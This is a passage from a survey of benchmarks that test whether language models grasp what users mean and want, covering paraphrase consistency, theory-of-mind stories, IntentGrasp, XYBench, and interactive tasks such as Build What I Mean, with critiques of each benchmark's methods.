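| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | Share |
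|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 11 and 21 are each 5 away from 16, and 5² = 25 | 25 | 25/30, about 83% |
| Articulation | each phrasing is 1 away from the average for its intent, and 1² = 1 | 1 | 1/30, about 3% |
| Residual | variance within each prompt | 4 | 4/30, about 13% |

This model does well. Its answers change mainly because the question changes, and the phrasing hardly matters.

### Translation chains and results

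The experiment needed many ways of asking each question without changing its meaning, which are hard even for people to write. Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 translate each English question into one language, then another, and then back into English. At least one of the languages was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, because translating through languages so different from English tends to change the wording more. GPT-4.1 also checked that the meaning had stayed the same. From 500 candidates for each question, the researchers kept the ten that differed most from one another.

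Two people then checked a sample of 200 paraphrases and judged that 95% and 91% of them, respectively, preserved the intent. When a paraphrase does change the meaning a little, the method penalizes the model for responding to the change.

The questions required rough estimates in transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each domain had 24 questions, and each question had a slot with 12 possible fillings, which served as the intents. For example, one question was how much energy an adult uses in an hour of some activity, and the fillings included walking, running and gardening. Three LLaMA models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Gemma 3 models (12 and 27 billion) answered each version of a question up to 25 times, for a total of nearly 1.8 million answers.

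The intent share was about 20% for the two small LLaMA models and about 50% for the three larger models. Most of the variation in the small models' answers was residual. For example, when the 3-billion-parameter model estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge in an hour, it gave nearly the same spread of numbers for mornings, evenings and weekends, and 93% of the variance was residual. But the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, possibly because the two families were trained differently.

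The larger models were also more affected by phrasing. One Gemma model estimated how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Its answers clustered around 40 hours for some phrasings, fell between 60 and 80 for others, and were often above 100 for the rest. The small models can look better because little of their variation comes from phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans warn against treating this as evidence of understanding, since a model that barely reacts to the question will barely react to its wording either.

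The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model had the highest intent share in transport and in health and nutrition, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest in the other three domains. Phrasing mattered more in social planning than in health, transport or personal finance.

Comparing domains requires some caution, because the shares depend on how far apart the correct answers are. Suppose people wait only slightly longer for a doctor than for a bus, and the model's averages for the doctor are 12 and 14 minutes. The model is just as steady as before, but its intent share falls from 25/30 to 1/6. A domain can therefore score badly because its questions have similar answers. Comparisons between models are safer, since all five answered the same questions.

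In a smaller experiment, the models decided whether a bank should lend to each of 12 invented applicants. The researchers measured variation with entropy, which works for both yes-or-no and numerical answers. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model responded strongly to differences between applicants, but its decisions also depended noticeably on how the bank's instructions were phrased.

### What consistency misses

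Suppose the model in the worked example always mistakes buses for doctors and doctors for buses. Its averages become 20 and 22 minutes for the bus, and 10 and 12 for the doctor. The table doesn't change, so the model's intent share is still 83% even though it has misread every request.

Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that they measure consistency, not correctness. They imagine asking a model about 2023 when it has seen economic data only up to 2020. They argue that if it gives the same outdated answer however the question is phrased, it has understood what the user wants and only lacks the facts. That seems right for this model, but a model that had the facts and consistently answered about the wrong year would get the same score.

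They also suggest applying the method to whether each answer is right, which would show whether errors are concentrated in certain intents or phrasings. This helps when a model is sometimes wrong, but if it is always wrong, there is no variation to explain and only its accuracy shows the problem. The shares of variation are therefore best reported alongside accuracy, to help find where a model's errors come from.

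A deeper limitation is that paraphrase tests assume a prompt's words determine its intent. In the formal definition, every prompt has exactly one intent. In the experiment, the intent is the word in the slot, so a model can follow a change of intent by detecting that "walking" has become "running", without identifying whether the person asking wants to lose weight or to eat enough before a race. The definition also cannot handle a sentence like "It's late", which can mean yes to an offer of coffee from one person and no from another, unless the prompt includes the missing background.

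Kunievsky and Evans's example of a traveller has this problem. They suggest that the request for a faster way to Terminal B could also be phrased as "How do I get to the gate for flight 718?" That could work for someone about to miss the flight, but someone with three hours to spare might ask the same question and prefer a route past the restaurants.

The assumption also fails in the other direction, because a different phrasing can be evidence of a different goal. Clark's caller would have asked about one credit card by name if she had owned only that card, so the restaurateur could infer from "credit cards" that she probably had more than one. A model that ignored all such choices of wording would do well on consistency tests but understand people less well.

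Test builders tend to remove items that would show a difference between what a question logically means and what the person asking it wants. Zhang and colleagues excluded from their experiments any pair on which fewer than four of their five raters agreed. One such pair asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and why 21st-century music is so different from 20th-century music. Three raters said the questions differed in meaning, and two said they did not. The two were logically correct, because if one kind of music differs from the other, the reverse is also true. But a person who asks why 21st-century music is so different probably wants to hear about 21st-century music.

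## Written tests of what a speaker means or wants

In some written tests, the answer depends on what a speaker means or wants, so a model cannot pass just by comparing the literal content of two sentences. The simplest of these tests cover implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without saying it, such as the passer-by's hint that the garage may be open.

### Hints

*Large Language Models Are Not Zero-Shot Communicators* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, a person asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other answers, "I wore gloves." The researchers checked whether a model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" as the meaning of the reply. Most models did little better than chance. Models trained further to follow instructions did much better, but still fell well short of people, who were right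 about 86% of the time. In a later version of the study, GPT-4 roughly matched people when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

*A Fine-grained Comparison of Pragmatic Language Understanding in Humans and Language Models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2023) covers seven kinds of inference, including irony, metaphor and indirect requests. In one item, a man is leaving the house when his wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks whether he is going out. The options include the right answer, that she wants him to take the bag, and the literal one, that she wants to know his plans. The largest models were usually right, and when they were wrong they tended to choose the literal option, as people did. They had more trouble with humour and irony.

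The fingerprints item tests whether the model understands what the speaker means, not what anyone wants. A detective and an accomplice could both ask the question and would understand the reply, but they would want very different things to happen next. The rubbish item does involve a goal, but it is printed among the options, so the model only has to recognise it.

### Stories about false beliefs

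What people want help with often depends on what they believe, and they can be mistaken. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others and to work out how these affect their actions. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. A child passes the test by saying that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate, even though the child knows it contains popcorn.

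Kosinski (2024) gave 11 models 40 tasks of this kind in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each task included matched stories in which the character's belief was true, for example because the label was accurate. A model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly about all eight stories. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while the smaller and older models solved none.

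Ullman (2023) made small changes to such stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label. Ullman argued that researchers should start sceptical and give odd failures like this more weight than a high average score.

That standard makes sense for deciding whether a model keeps track of what people can see, because a model that did so would be unlikely to fail when the bag is transparent. It is less helpful for predicting how often an assistant will make mistakes, which depends on how common such cases are. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, so Ullman's method is now more useful than his result. Like the HANS test of entailment, it changes a detail so that a familiar shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

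### From belief to behaviour

*SimpleToM* (2024) tests separately whether a model can tell what a character knows and whether it can use that to predict and judge what the character does. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers. In the paper's tests, the leading models of 2024 were much better at stating what characters knew than at predicting or judging what they did.

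Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters for this gap. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about reasonableness. It consistently predicted that people would act on facts that it had said they did not know. Its overall score of 51.5% was close to chance, but the model was not guessing, since guessing would have got about half of the behaviour questions right.

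Saxena and colleagues consider whether such a model lacks some of the reasoning it needs to get from a belief to an action, or has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it. To find out, they tried several kinds of help. Reminding the Llama model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%. Adding a brief round of training on an answered question about a related situation raised it to 69.7%. Help therefore fixed much of the problem, although the researchers caution that this does not prove the model had the knowledge all along. Putting an answered example in the prompt instead raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the score on reasonableness to 14.0%.

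The gap also depends on the test. On SimpleToM it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models, when the researchers counted behaviour and reasonableness together. On OpenToM, another set of stories, it was never more than 8.5 points, and on DynToM, which follows characters' mental states over time, one model did better on the applied questions. The SimpleToM results therefore don't show that language models in general cannot act on what they know about people. SimpleToM may be especially hard because each story starts by drawing the reader's attention to the fact that the character doesn't know. But an assistant often knows something its user does not, and users rarely remind it of this.

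Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that most of these tests measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a particular partner. For example, a model facing someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors shows literal theory of mind by predicting rock and functional theory of mind by playing paper. The researchers found that many open models could predict the moves of very simple partners but struggled to respond sensibly.

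Their explanation resembles Schlangen's point about Steff's exam, that examiners can count on a person who predicts rock to play paper, but can't count on a model to do the same. An assistant shopping with Mary would need to tell her about the mould, not just predict that she would pay.

### IntentGrasp

The model never has to help the characters in these stories. In *IntentGrasp*, Yin, Li and Carenini (2026) set out to test how well models understand intent, directly and on a much larger scale. They combined 49 existing collections of text from 12 domains, including banking queries, customer support calls, tutoring dialogues, hate speech and scientific papers. The collections already had labels for intent, but many of the labels were too terse to make sense on their own, so the researchers rewrote about 2,000 labels as fuller statements. For example, "uses", a label for why a scientist cites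 a paper, became "To use data, methods, etc., from the cited paper."

Every item is a multiple-choice question with up to ten options. The wrong options are drawn at random from the labels of the same collection. Some items have several right answers, so the score is F1, which rewards a model for finding the right options and penalises it for choosing wrong ones.

Yin and colleagues tested 20 models on an "All Set" of 12,909 items and a "Gem Set" of 470 harder ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the All Set, at just under 60%. On the Gem Set, no model reached 25%, and 17 of the 20 scored below 15.2%, the score expected from random guessing. The researchers reported human performance of about 81%.

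The below-chance scores are mostly due to how the researchers chose the Gem Set, so they are not good evidence that most models are worse than random guessing at understanding intentions. The researchers ran 11 open models on the All Set, kept only the items that all 11 got wrong, and then removed some of these to balance the domains. The same 11 models make up most of the 17 that scored below chance.

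| Models | Part in choosing the Gem Set | All Set | Gem Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 open models | their errors determined which items qualified | 27–49% | 3–7% |
| 9 proprietary models | none | 40–60% | 6–25% |

The open models scored between 0% and 4.4% on the run the researchers used for the selection, where they could score above zero only through partial credit. The reported averages include this run. When the researchers shuffled the options and tried again, the open models still scored only about 3% to 9%, so they were mostly making the same mistakes and not just favouring an option because of its position.

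The proprietary models had no part in the selection, but six of the nine still scored below chance. If the models made mistakes independently, these nine would have done about as well on the Gem Set as on similar items from the All Set. They scored much lower, so they share many of the open models' mistakes. This is probably because the models have the same misconceptions about what people want, or because the labels are wrong or debatable, in which case a careful reader would often be marked wrong too. Keeping only the items that every model fails selects for both problems.

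Testing people on the Gem Set would help to tell them apart, but nobody reports having done so. Yin and colleagues instead estimated human performance at 81.1% for the All Set and 83.3% for the Gem Set, using the papers behind the original collections and mostly relying on how often annotators had agreed with each other. For the Gem Set, they averaged the collections' figures, weighted by how many items each contributed. This assumes that people would find these items no harder than the rest of the collection they came from, but people probably disagree more than usual about items that 11 models get wrong. Of the 470 items, 111 come from collections with no human figure, and another 50 count as 100% because a single expert labelled their collection. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is an imperfect substitute for testing people. With only 470 items, testing people directly would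 be cheap.

A training experiment also suggests that labelling conventions matter. After the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on IntentGrasp's training data, its score on the All Set rose from 38% to 71%, well above that of any proprietary model. They then repeated the training, leaving out one domain each time and testing the model on it. The model improved in every omitted domain, which the researchers describe as strong evidence that the skill generalises, but in most domains the gain on the All Set was small. In empathetic conversation, for example, training on all the domains raised the score from 18% to 69%, but training on the other 11 raised it by only one point. A model that had learned to understand people better in general should have gained more. It had probably learned, to a large extent, how each collection's annotators used their labels.

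The All Set is therefore the more informative part of IntentGrasp. It shows that the leading models of spring 2026 often disagreed with annotators about the purpose of a text. The Gem Set is useful as a list of cases for people to examine, but its scores do not measure how well models understand intent.

### Asking for the wrong thing

In the XY problem, a person wants to achieve one thing, assumes that a certain method will work, and asks only about the method. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of a baker whose frosting won't stay on the cupcakes because they haven't cooled enough. The baker asks how to make the frosting thicker. Advice to add cornflour would answer the question, but the frosting still wouldn't stay on.

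XYBench is a benchmark of such questions from the research institute Ai2 and several partners. A model can't pass it by being consistent, as it could on Kunievsky and Evans's division of variance, because its answer has to serve a particular goal. PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes how Ai2's team assembled its 8,115 questions:

- **Stack Overflow (1,557 questions):** real programming questions to which someone had responded by mentioning the "XY problem".
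- **Stack Exchange (184):** real questions from 17 related sites, on subjects such as electronics.
- **Hand-picked (102):** questions about cooking, sewing, DIY and the like, from forums, Reddit and conversations at work.
- **WikiHow (6,272):** questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented from how-to articles, by picking a step that beginners tend to get wrong.

For each question from the two Stack sites, Claude also read the best human answers and wrote down the stated request and the intended one. For example, someone might ask for a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to extract data from XML, a structured file format. The intended request is for the data, which a program made for reading XML would extract more reliably. GPT-5 then judged whether answering the stated request or the intended one would help more, and the team dropped questions for which answering the stated request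 was good enough.

When people checked samples of the result, all five of the things they checked were right in 84% of Stack Overflow cases but only 68.5% of WikiHow cases. The WikiHow portion, which is more than three-quarters of the benchmark, therefore has fairly rough labels, and the Stack Overflow results are more trustworthy.

In XYBench, a good response can have three parts: an answer to the stated request, an explanation of why that would not achieve the goal, and an alternative that would. Model answers are long and full of alternatives, and a phrase like "the best way is" may not match what the answer recommends. The grader, a Claude model, therefore works through an answer in small units instead of giving one overall verdict. It checks whether the answer includes a solution to the real goal, focuses on that goal, and identifies the misconception.

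On the Stack Overflow questions, the five models tested included a solution to the real goal in 59–71% of their answers, but focused on that goal in only 35–41%. Of the top-rated human answers, 55% focused on the real goal. The labels came partly from those same human answers, which should have given people an advantage, yet the other 45% still had a different focus. Experienced programmers evidently do not agree that one should always redirect the person asking.

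Given two answers to choose from, the models picked the one focused on the real goal 71–84% of the time. The team takes this as evidence that models can recognise the better answer but do not write it. That fits the pattern in SimpleToM, but choosing is easier for two reasons that have little to do with understanding. First, the goal-focused answer already contains the hidden goal, so the model does not have to work it out. Second, the questions had been filtered to keep those on which GPT-5 preferred the goal-focused answer, and other models are likely to share that preference.

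A small further experiment supports the team's view. When the prompt also asked the models to correct any misconceptions, they identified them more often, by 10 to 22 percentage points on Stack Overflow, but the focus of their answers hardly changed. They still did not build their answers around the misconceptions they found.

The problem is more serious in medicine. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Pu and colleagues test models on patients' real questions that contain false assumptions. They point out that safe medical communication typically means addressing the misconception, then responding to the patient's underlying situation rather than the original question.

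Bad advice from the user may also do more damage during a longer task than in a single answer. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to existing benchmarks and measured how much the scores of five models fell. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions with one answer each, scores fell by 6–16% of their original value. On τ²-bench, in which a model handles customer-service requests from a simulated user, they fell by 11–37%, even though the simulated user had instructions to back down if the model objected. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and Wu and colleagues produced the bad suggestions differently for each benchmark. Still, a model that resists a misleading hint in a written question may not resist one from a customer.

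### Whether to ask

The main advantage of written tests is control. A researcher can make the bag transparent without changing the rest of the story, or ask the same model three questions about Mary. If a live conversation went badly, it would be hard to tell whether the model had misjudged what Mary knew, failed to predict what she would do, or not thought to warn her.

But in none of these tests does the model have to decide whether to ask. The multiple-choice tests do not offer it as an option, and a clarification question is not among the three parts of a good XYBench response. For the cupcakes, asking may well be the best thing to do. Suppose the model thinks there is an 80% chance that they are too warm. Bad advice would cost the baker 30 minutes and a batch of frosting, while answering a question would take a minute. If the model simply assumes that the cupcakes are warm, the average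 loss is 0.2 × 30, or 6 minutes, so it should ask. If it were 98% sure, the average loss would be about half a minute, and it should just answer. More generally, if *p* is the probability that the model's best guess is right, *L* is the cost of a wrong guess and *c* is the cost of asking, a question that is sure to settle the matter is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

The model could also cover both cases in one reply by telling the baker to let the cupcakes cool if they are warm and to thicken the frosting if they are not. A sensible person would often write this on a forum, where an answer to a clarifying question might take a day. Such a reply includes a solution to the real goal but does not clearly focus on it, so some of the gap between 59–71% and 35–41% may come from reasonable caution rather than from failing to recognize the goal.

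XYBench's WikiHow questions make this more likely. When Claude wrote them, it removed clues that would give away the real goal and added reasons for the stated request, such as not wanting to waste expensive icing sugar. There is more reason to ask for clarification when a question reveals less about the goal.

A test-maker could add "ask the baker something" to the options and give credit for it when the inequality holds. That would test whether the model asks when it should, but not whether it asks about the temperature of the cupcakes rather than the brand of the sugar, or whether it changes its advice when the baker replies that the cupcakes came out of the oven five minutes ago.

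## Tasks in a small shared world

To find out what a model would do with the baker's reply, researchers need someone to give the reply and a way to tell whether the model's next move was right. They can get both by putting the model in a small world with a partner, either a person or a program, where both handle the same objects, such as coloured blocks on a grid or dishes in a simulated house. The model has to work out the partner's goal. The experimenter already knows it, and can check what the model builds or fetches against it.

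Because the experimenter knows the partner's goal, nobody has to judge afterwards what the partner wanted. Such judgments may have caused much of the trouble with IntentGrasp's labels. But Haugeland's complaint about SHRDLU's blocks applies here too, so success in such a world is weak evidence of success outside it.

### From blocks to household robots

Much of this work builds on *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (2019), in which Anjali Narayan-Chen and colleagues used Minecraft, a block-building video game. An "architect" who knows the target structure types instructions to a "builder" who doesn't. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, describe an exchange in which the architect asks for another block on a finished row without naming a colour. The builder assumes it should match the last block, and the architect corrects the mistake.

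Two contests called IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding), held in 2021 and 2022, gave programs the builder's role. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes the data behind them. People read 8,136 short building instructions and either carried them out or marked them as unclear and wrote a clarification question. They marked 13% as unclear, and mostly asked about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which blocks to change. But when three annotators reassessed 100 of the instructions, their agreement was only "fair" by the usual standard. Whether an instruction is unclear evidently depends on who reads it, so a program that had to predict the "unclear" labels was partly predicting one person's judgment.

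The contest's clarification tasks were also static. Programs predicted whether an instruction needed a question and ranked questions that people had already written, but nobody answered the questions. The building agents did act in the game world, but the best scored only 0.254, where 1 is a perfect match with the target, and the people who tried the top agents reported that none finished the job. The automatic score was also flawed, because it took credit away from correct structures built in slightly the wrong place.

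*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) sets the problem in a simulated household described in text. The robot first watches a person work towards a goal it doesn't know. In one example, she takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the counter and asks, "can you hand me that one on the table please?" She wants a knife, but only her earlier actions make that clear. Wan and colleagues sorted the requests into four levels of difficulty and compared several programs with people, who played 25 episodes at each level.

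| Level | What the robot needs to work out | People | Hand-written rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | what the words literally pick out | 92% | 95% | 22% |
| 2 | also the person's goal | 80% | 28% | 7% |
| 3 | also why she chose those words | 36% | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | something it cannot know without finding out more | 16% | 18% | 6% |

The hand-written rule assumed that people ask for the same sort of thing they have just been handling. It worked when the words were clear and mostly failed when they were not. These programs are now only of historical interest, but the human scores are still useful. Level 4 was designed so that people would do badly. Wan and colleagues explain that the low human scores at level 3 were partly due to a flaw in the test. The program wrote requests as if the listener already knew the person's goal, so it sometimes left out too much. They later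 released a corrected version, and the human score at level 3 rose from 20% to 40% in the harder setting, where players could see only what was near them. An experimenter who knows the goal can therefore still write requests that don't give anyone enough information to work it out, and cannot notice the problem without a human score.

The software let the robot ask the simulated person questions. The learning programs of the time couldn't do this, so Wan and colleagues switched the option off for people too, to keep the comparison fair.

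In *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024), the person keeps moving after making a request. Suppose she asks for a cup, says she will be in the bathroom and walks off, but the house has two bathrooms. A sensible helper watches just long enough to see which one she enters. Watching her takes time but removes doubt about what she wants, much as asking a question does.

Min and colleagues tested a robot that used GPT-4o to plan, and gave it perfect vision so that only its reasoning could fail. On a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, it scored 74–81% when nothing relevant had moved, but only 29–38% when the person was walking. Among the walking tasks, it succeeded in 75% of the ambiguous ones and 15% of the clear ones, where the person could only be going to one place. The robot often followed her even in the clear tasks, and following her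 for more than 50 steps counted as a failure. When it failed in the ambiguous tasks, it had often stopped following her too early.

### What a good helper would believe

To say whether a helper checks too much or too little, a tester needs to know how uncertain the helper ought to be. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, supply a standard with a method called CLIPS. It models how a cooperative person would act and speak if she had a given goal, and then reasons backwards from what she did and said. In simplified form:

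belief in a goal ∝ P(goal) × P(her actions | her plan) × P(her instruction | her plan)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the prior, or how likely the goal seemed before she did anything. The next is the probability that someone with a plan for reaching that goal would have acted as she did, assuming people usually choose efficient actions. The last is the probability that someone with that plan would have used those words, which Tan and colleagues estimate using a language model. The helper calculates the product for each possible goal and divides each product by their sum, so the beliefs add up to one.

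Suppose the cook is making either sandwiches or steak. It is dinner time, so steak seems a little more likely. Then she puts a loaf on the board and says, "Pass me the knife."

| Goal | Prior | Puts out a loaf | Says "Pass me the knife" | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 83% |
| Steak | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 17% |

The words alone would have left the helper undecided, since 0.4 × 0.3 and 0.6 × 0.2 both equal 0.12. The loaf alone would have made her 77% sure of sandwiches, and the words and loaf together make her 83% sure.

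CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. If fetching the wrong knife wastes 30 seconds, bringing the bread knife wastes 5 seconds on average and bringing the steak knife wastes 25, so the helper should bring the bread knife. Asking a three-second question would be better still, but CLIPS can't ask questions, and Tan and colleagues leave that ability to future work.

They also point out that a helper reasoning about a joint plan can go wrong if it treats its own behaviour as evidence. It may notice that it has been standing still and conclude that the person's goal must need no help. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs based on the person's actions but not its own.

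Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person needs coloured keys to reach one of four gems. On average, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for people who judged the same scenes. It averaged 0.55 with only the person's words and 0.31 with only the person's actions. GPT-4V, a model from 2023 that saw a single picture of each scene, averaged 0.29. CLIPS could also do more than the person asked, as in one puzzle where the person asked for a red key but needed two, and it fetched both.

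It had advantages that an assistant in ordinary use lacks, including the rules of the world and a complete list of possible goals. It also assumed that the speaker was cooperative and that her words would fit her plan. Some people's requests are less reliable, and a good helper has to learn who those people are.

### Pia and Lisa

Bila and colleagues test this kind of learning with a benchmark called Build What I Mean. A model follows building instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. A typical instruction is to stack three blue blocks and then two blocks to the left of the tower. It doesn't give a colour for the two blocks, but a listener would naturally assume they are blue too. Other instructions leave out the height of a stack, and a listener would naturally assume it is as tall as the previous one.

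When a speaker leaves something out, the natural assumption is always right for Pia but often wrong for Lisa, whose two blocks might turn out to be green. In terms of the formula, Pia would almost never say just "two blocks" if she wanted green ones, so those words are strong evidence for blue. They are much weaker evidence when they come from Lisa, who might well say them when she wants green.

Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which 8 are complete and 12 leave out a colour or a number. For Lisa, the natural assumption about the missing detail is right in only 4 of the 12. The model receives everything as text and answers with the colours and coordinates of the blocks. After each attempt it is told what the speaker wanted, so it can learn not to rely on the natural assumption with Lisa.

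**Rating confidence.** In the first experiment, models could not ask questions. After each build, they rated how certain they were that it was right, from 1 to 4. Bila and colleagues ran 30 sessions each with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025.

The models did well in several ways. They built more than 95% of the complete instructions correctly and gave them high confidence ratings whoever was speaking. Without being told to, they carried over the last colour or height for 89–98% of Pia's omissions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini also distinguished between the speakers. Their ratings for incomplete instructions were about 0.6 and 0.3 points lower, respectively, for Lisa than for Pia, while Claude's were only 0.1 points lower. Ratings for Lisa's complete instructions stayed high, so the models were not simply rating everything she said lower.

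GPT-5.1 quickly began relying on the speaker again when Pia took over from Lisa, while Gemini continued to treat the speaker as unreliable. When asked to compare the two speakers, the models tended to report that Lisa left out more, although both left out the same amount. The models had detected a problem with Lisa's instructions but misdescribed it.

Bila and colleagues chose these three models partly because the models' confidence fell on ambiguous instructions in a pilot, so the three are not a random sample. The researchers dropped Grok-4.1 and a Llama model whose ratings were always near the maximum.

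In the second experiment, instead of giving ratings, models could ask one question per instruction, which another model always answered correctly. Models earned 10 points for a correct build, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

The rule for the baker's cupcakes applies here too. A wrong guess costs 20 points compared with a right one, so if *p* is the chance of guessing right, asking pays when

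(1 − *p*) × 20 > 5, or *p* < 0.75

Comparing the average scores gives the same result. A guess earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points, and a question followed by a correct build earns 5. Either way, the model learns what the speaker wanted, so it has no reason to guess just to gather evidence.

With Pia, *p* is 1. Guessing earns 10 points and asking earns 5, so the model should never ask. With Lisa, the natural assumption is right one time in three. Guessing loses 3.3 points on average, so the model should always ask. A perfect builder that knew this from the start would earn 340 points in a session of 40 instructions. A real builder would have to learn about Lisa first, but it could still reach 295 after three wrong guesses.

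The table compares the models with this policy and two simpler ones. Each model's accuracy and the number of questions it asked determine its points.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct builds | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Asks about every omission | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Never asks, makes the natural assumption | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
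| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 treated Pia correctly and Lisa wrongly, Gemini did the reverse, and Claude asked both about most omissions. All three earned less than a builder who never asked questions and always made the natural assumption.

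Some of the lost points came from building errors rather than poor questions. Gemini asked about nearly every omission and got a correct answer each time, yet it still built 14% of the structures wrongly. It must have made most of those errors after it had all the information it needed. Gemini built more accurately than GPT-5.1 but scored fewer points because its questions to Pia were wasted.

The experiment was small. The reported figures imply only four sessions per model. If so, Claude's one extra question to Lisa per session is a difference of 38 questions to 34, which could easily be chance. The difference between GPT-5.1, which hardly asked at all, and Gemini, which nearly always did, is far too large to be chance.

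Bila and colleagues conclude that models can detect an unreliable speaker without using that information, which would match the gap between knowing and applying in SimpleToM. The evidence is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations, such as overconfidence. GPT-5.1 gave Lisa's incomplete instructions an average rating of about 2.75 out of 4, and nobody knows what probability that represents. If GPT-5.1 assigned an 80% chance to being right, not asking was reasonable and its mistake was overconfidence. Having models state a probability in the same game where they can ask questions would help to settle this.

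Gemini's case is different because asking questions hid some of the evidence that the speakers differed. In the first experiment, Lisa's instructions led to wrong builds, which were easy to notice. A model that asks about every omission gets the right answer from both speakers, and the only remaining sign of a difference is that Pia's answers always match what the model would have assumed. Gemini could have detected this pattern and saved its points, but the pattern was subtler than the one it had to find when rating its confidence.

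The models were good at choosing what to ask. Of their 168 questions, 164 were about the missing colour or number. In one question, GPT-5.1 offered a guess for the speaker to confirm, asking whether a blue stack should be as tall as the green one beside it.

The human data come from an earlier study with the same instructions, in which people could type questions but never got answers. Of the 80 participants, 40 asked at least one question. Those 40 asked a question in response to 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, so they distinguished between the speakers more than Claude did.

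This does not show that people would win the game. They lost no points for asking and gained nothing from it, so their questions expressed doubt more than a judgment that an answer was worth losing points for. They also asked Pia more than five questions on average, while the best policy in the models' game is to ask her none. A fair comparison would give people the same answers as the models and deduct the same points for asking.

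The five-point penalty for asking a question matters a great deal. In a pilot without it, the models asked about almost every omission. The size of the penalty is also arbitrary, and it stays the same for every question, whereas a real person may put up with the first question and be annoyed by the fourth.

A written test could easily have missed all this. The three models would nearly always have chosen the right colour if given one of Pia's instructions and a list of colours. GPT-5.1 at least might have said it was less sure if shown a list of Lisa's past mistakes, but neither item would have shown that it then went ahead without asking.

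### Games between models

*Build What I Mean* covers one kind of inference in great detail, while *clembench*, a collection of dialogue games by Chalamalasetti, Götze, Schlangen and colleagues (2023), covers many abilities in less depth. Language models play both roles in most of the games. A program called the Game Master explains the rules to each player, passes messages between them and stops the game if a player keeps breaking the rules. In Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other has three chances to guess it. In a drawing game, one player describes a pattern on a grid and the other tries to reproduce it.

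One of the original games tests common ground. A model plays a customer who gives a travel agent the details of a trip. From time to time, the Game Master privately asks the model whether the agent already knows a particular detail, such as the destination. The right answer depends on what the model has told the agent so far, and guessing "yes" every time earns no credit.

In 2023 the models scored far below the near-perfect scores that the researchers expected of people, but by mid-2025 the gap had almost closed. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reports that people averaged 86.9 out of 100 on four of the games, while the best model, o3-mini, averaged 82.2. People were perfect at picking out a described pattern but scored only 72 at Wordle, a game of guessing five-letter words. Much stronger models have come out since, so people may no longer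 be ahead.

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, by Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, found that games like these separate stronger models from weaker ones better than standard benchmarks do. That makes them useful for ranking models, but a test can rank models well without measuring how well they understand people. In Taboo, the players have to cooperate skilfully, but neither has to discover what the other wants, because both know from the rules that they want the second player to guess the word.

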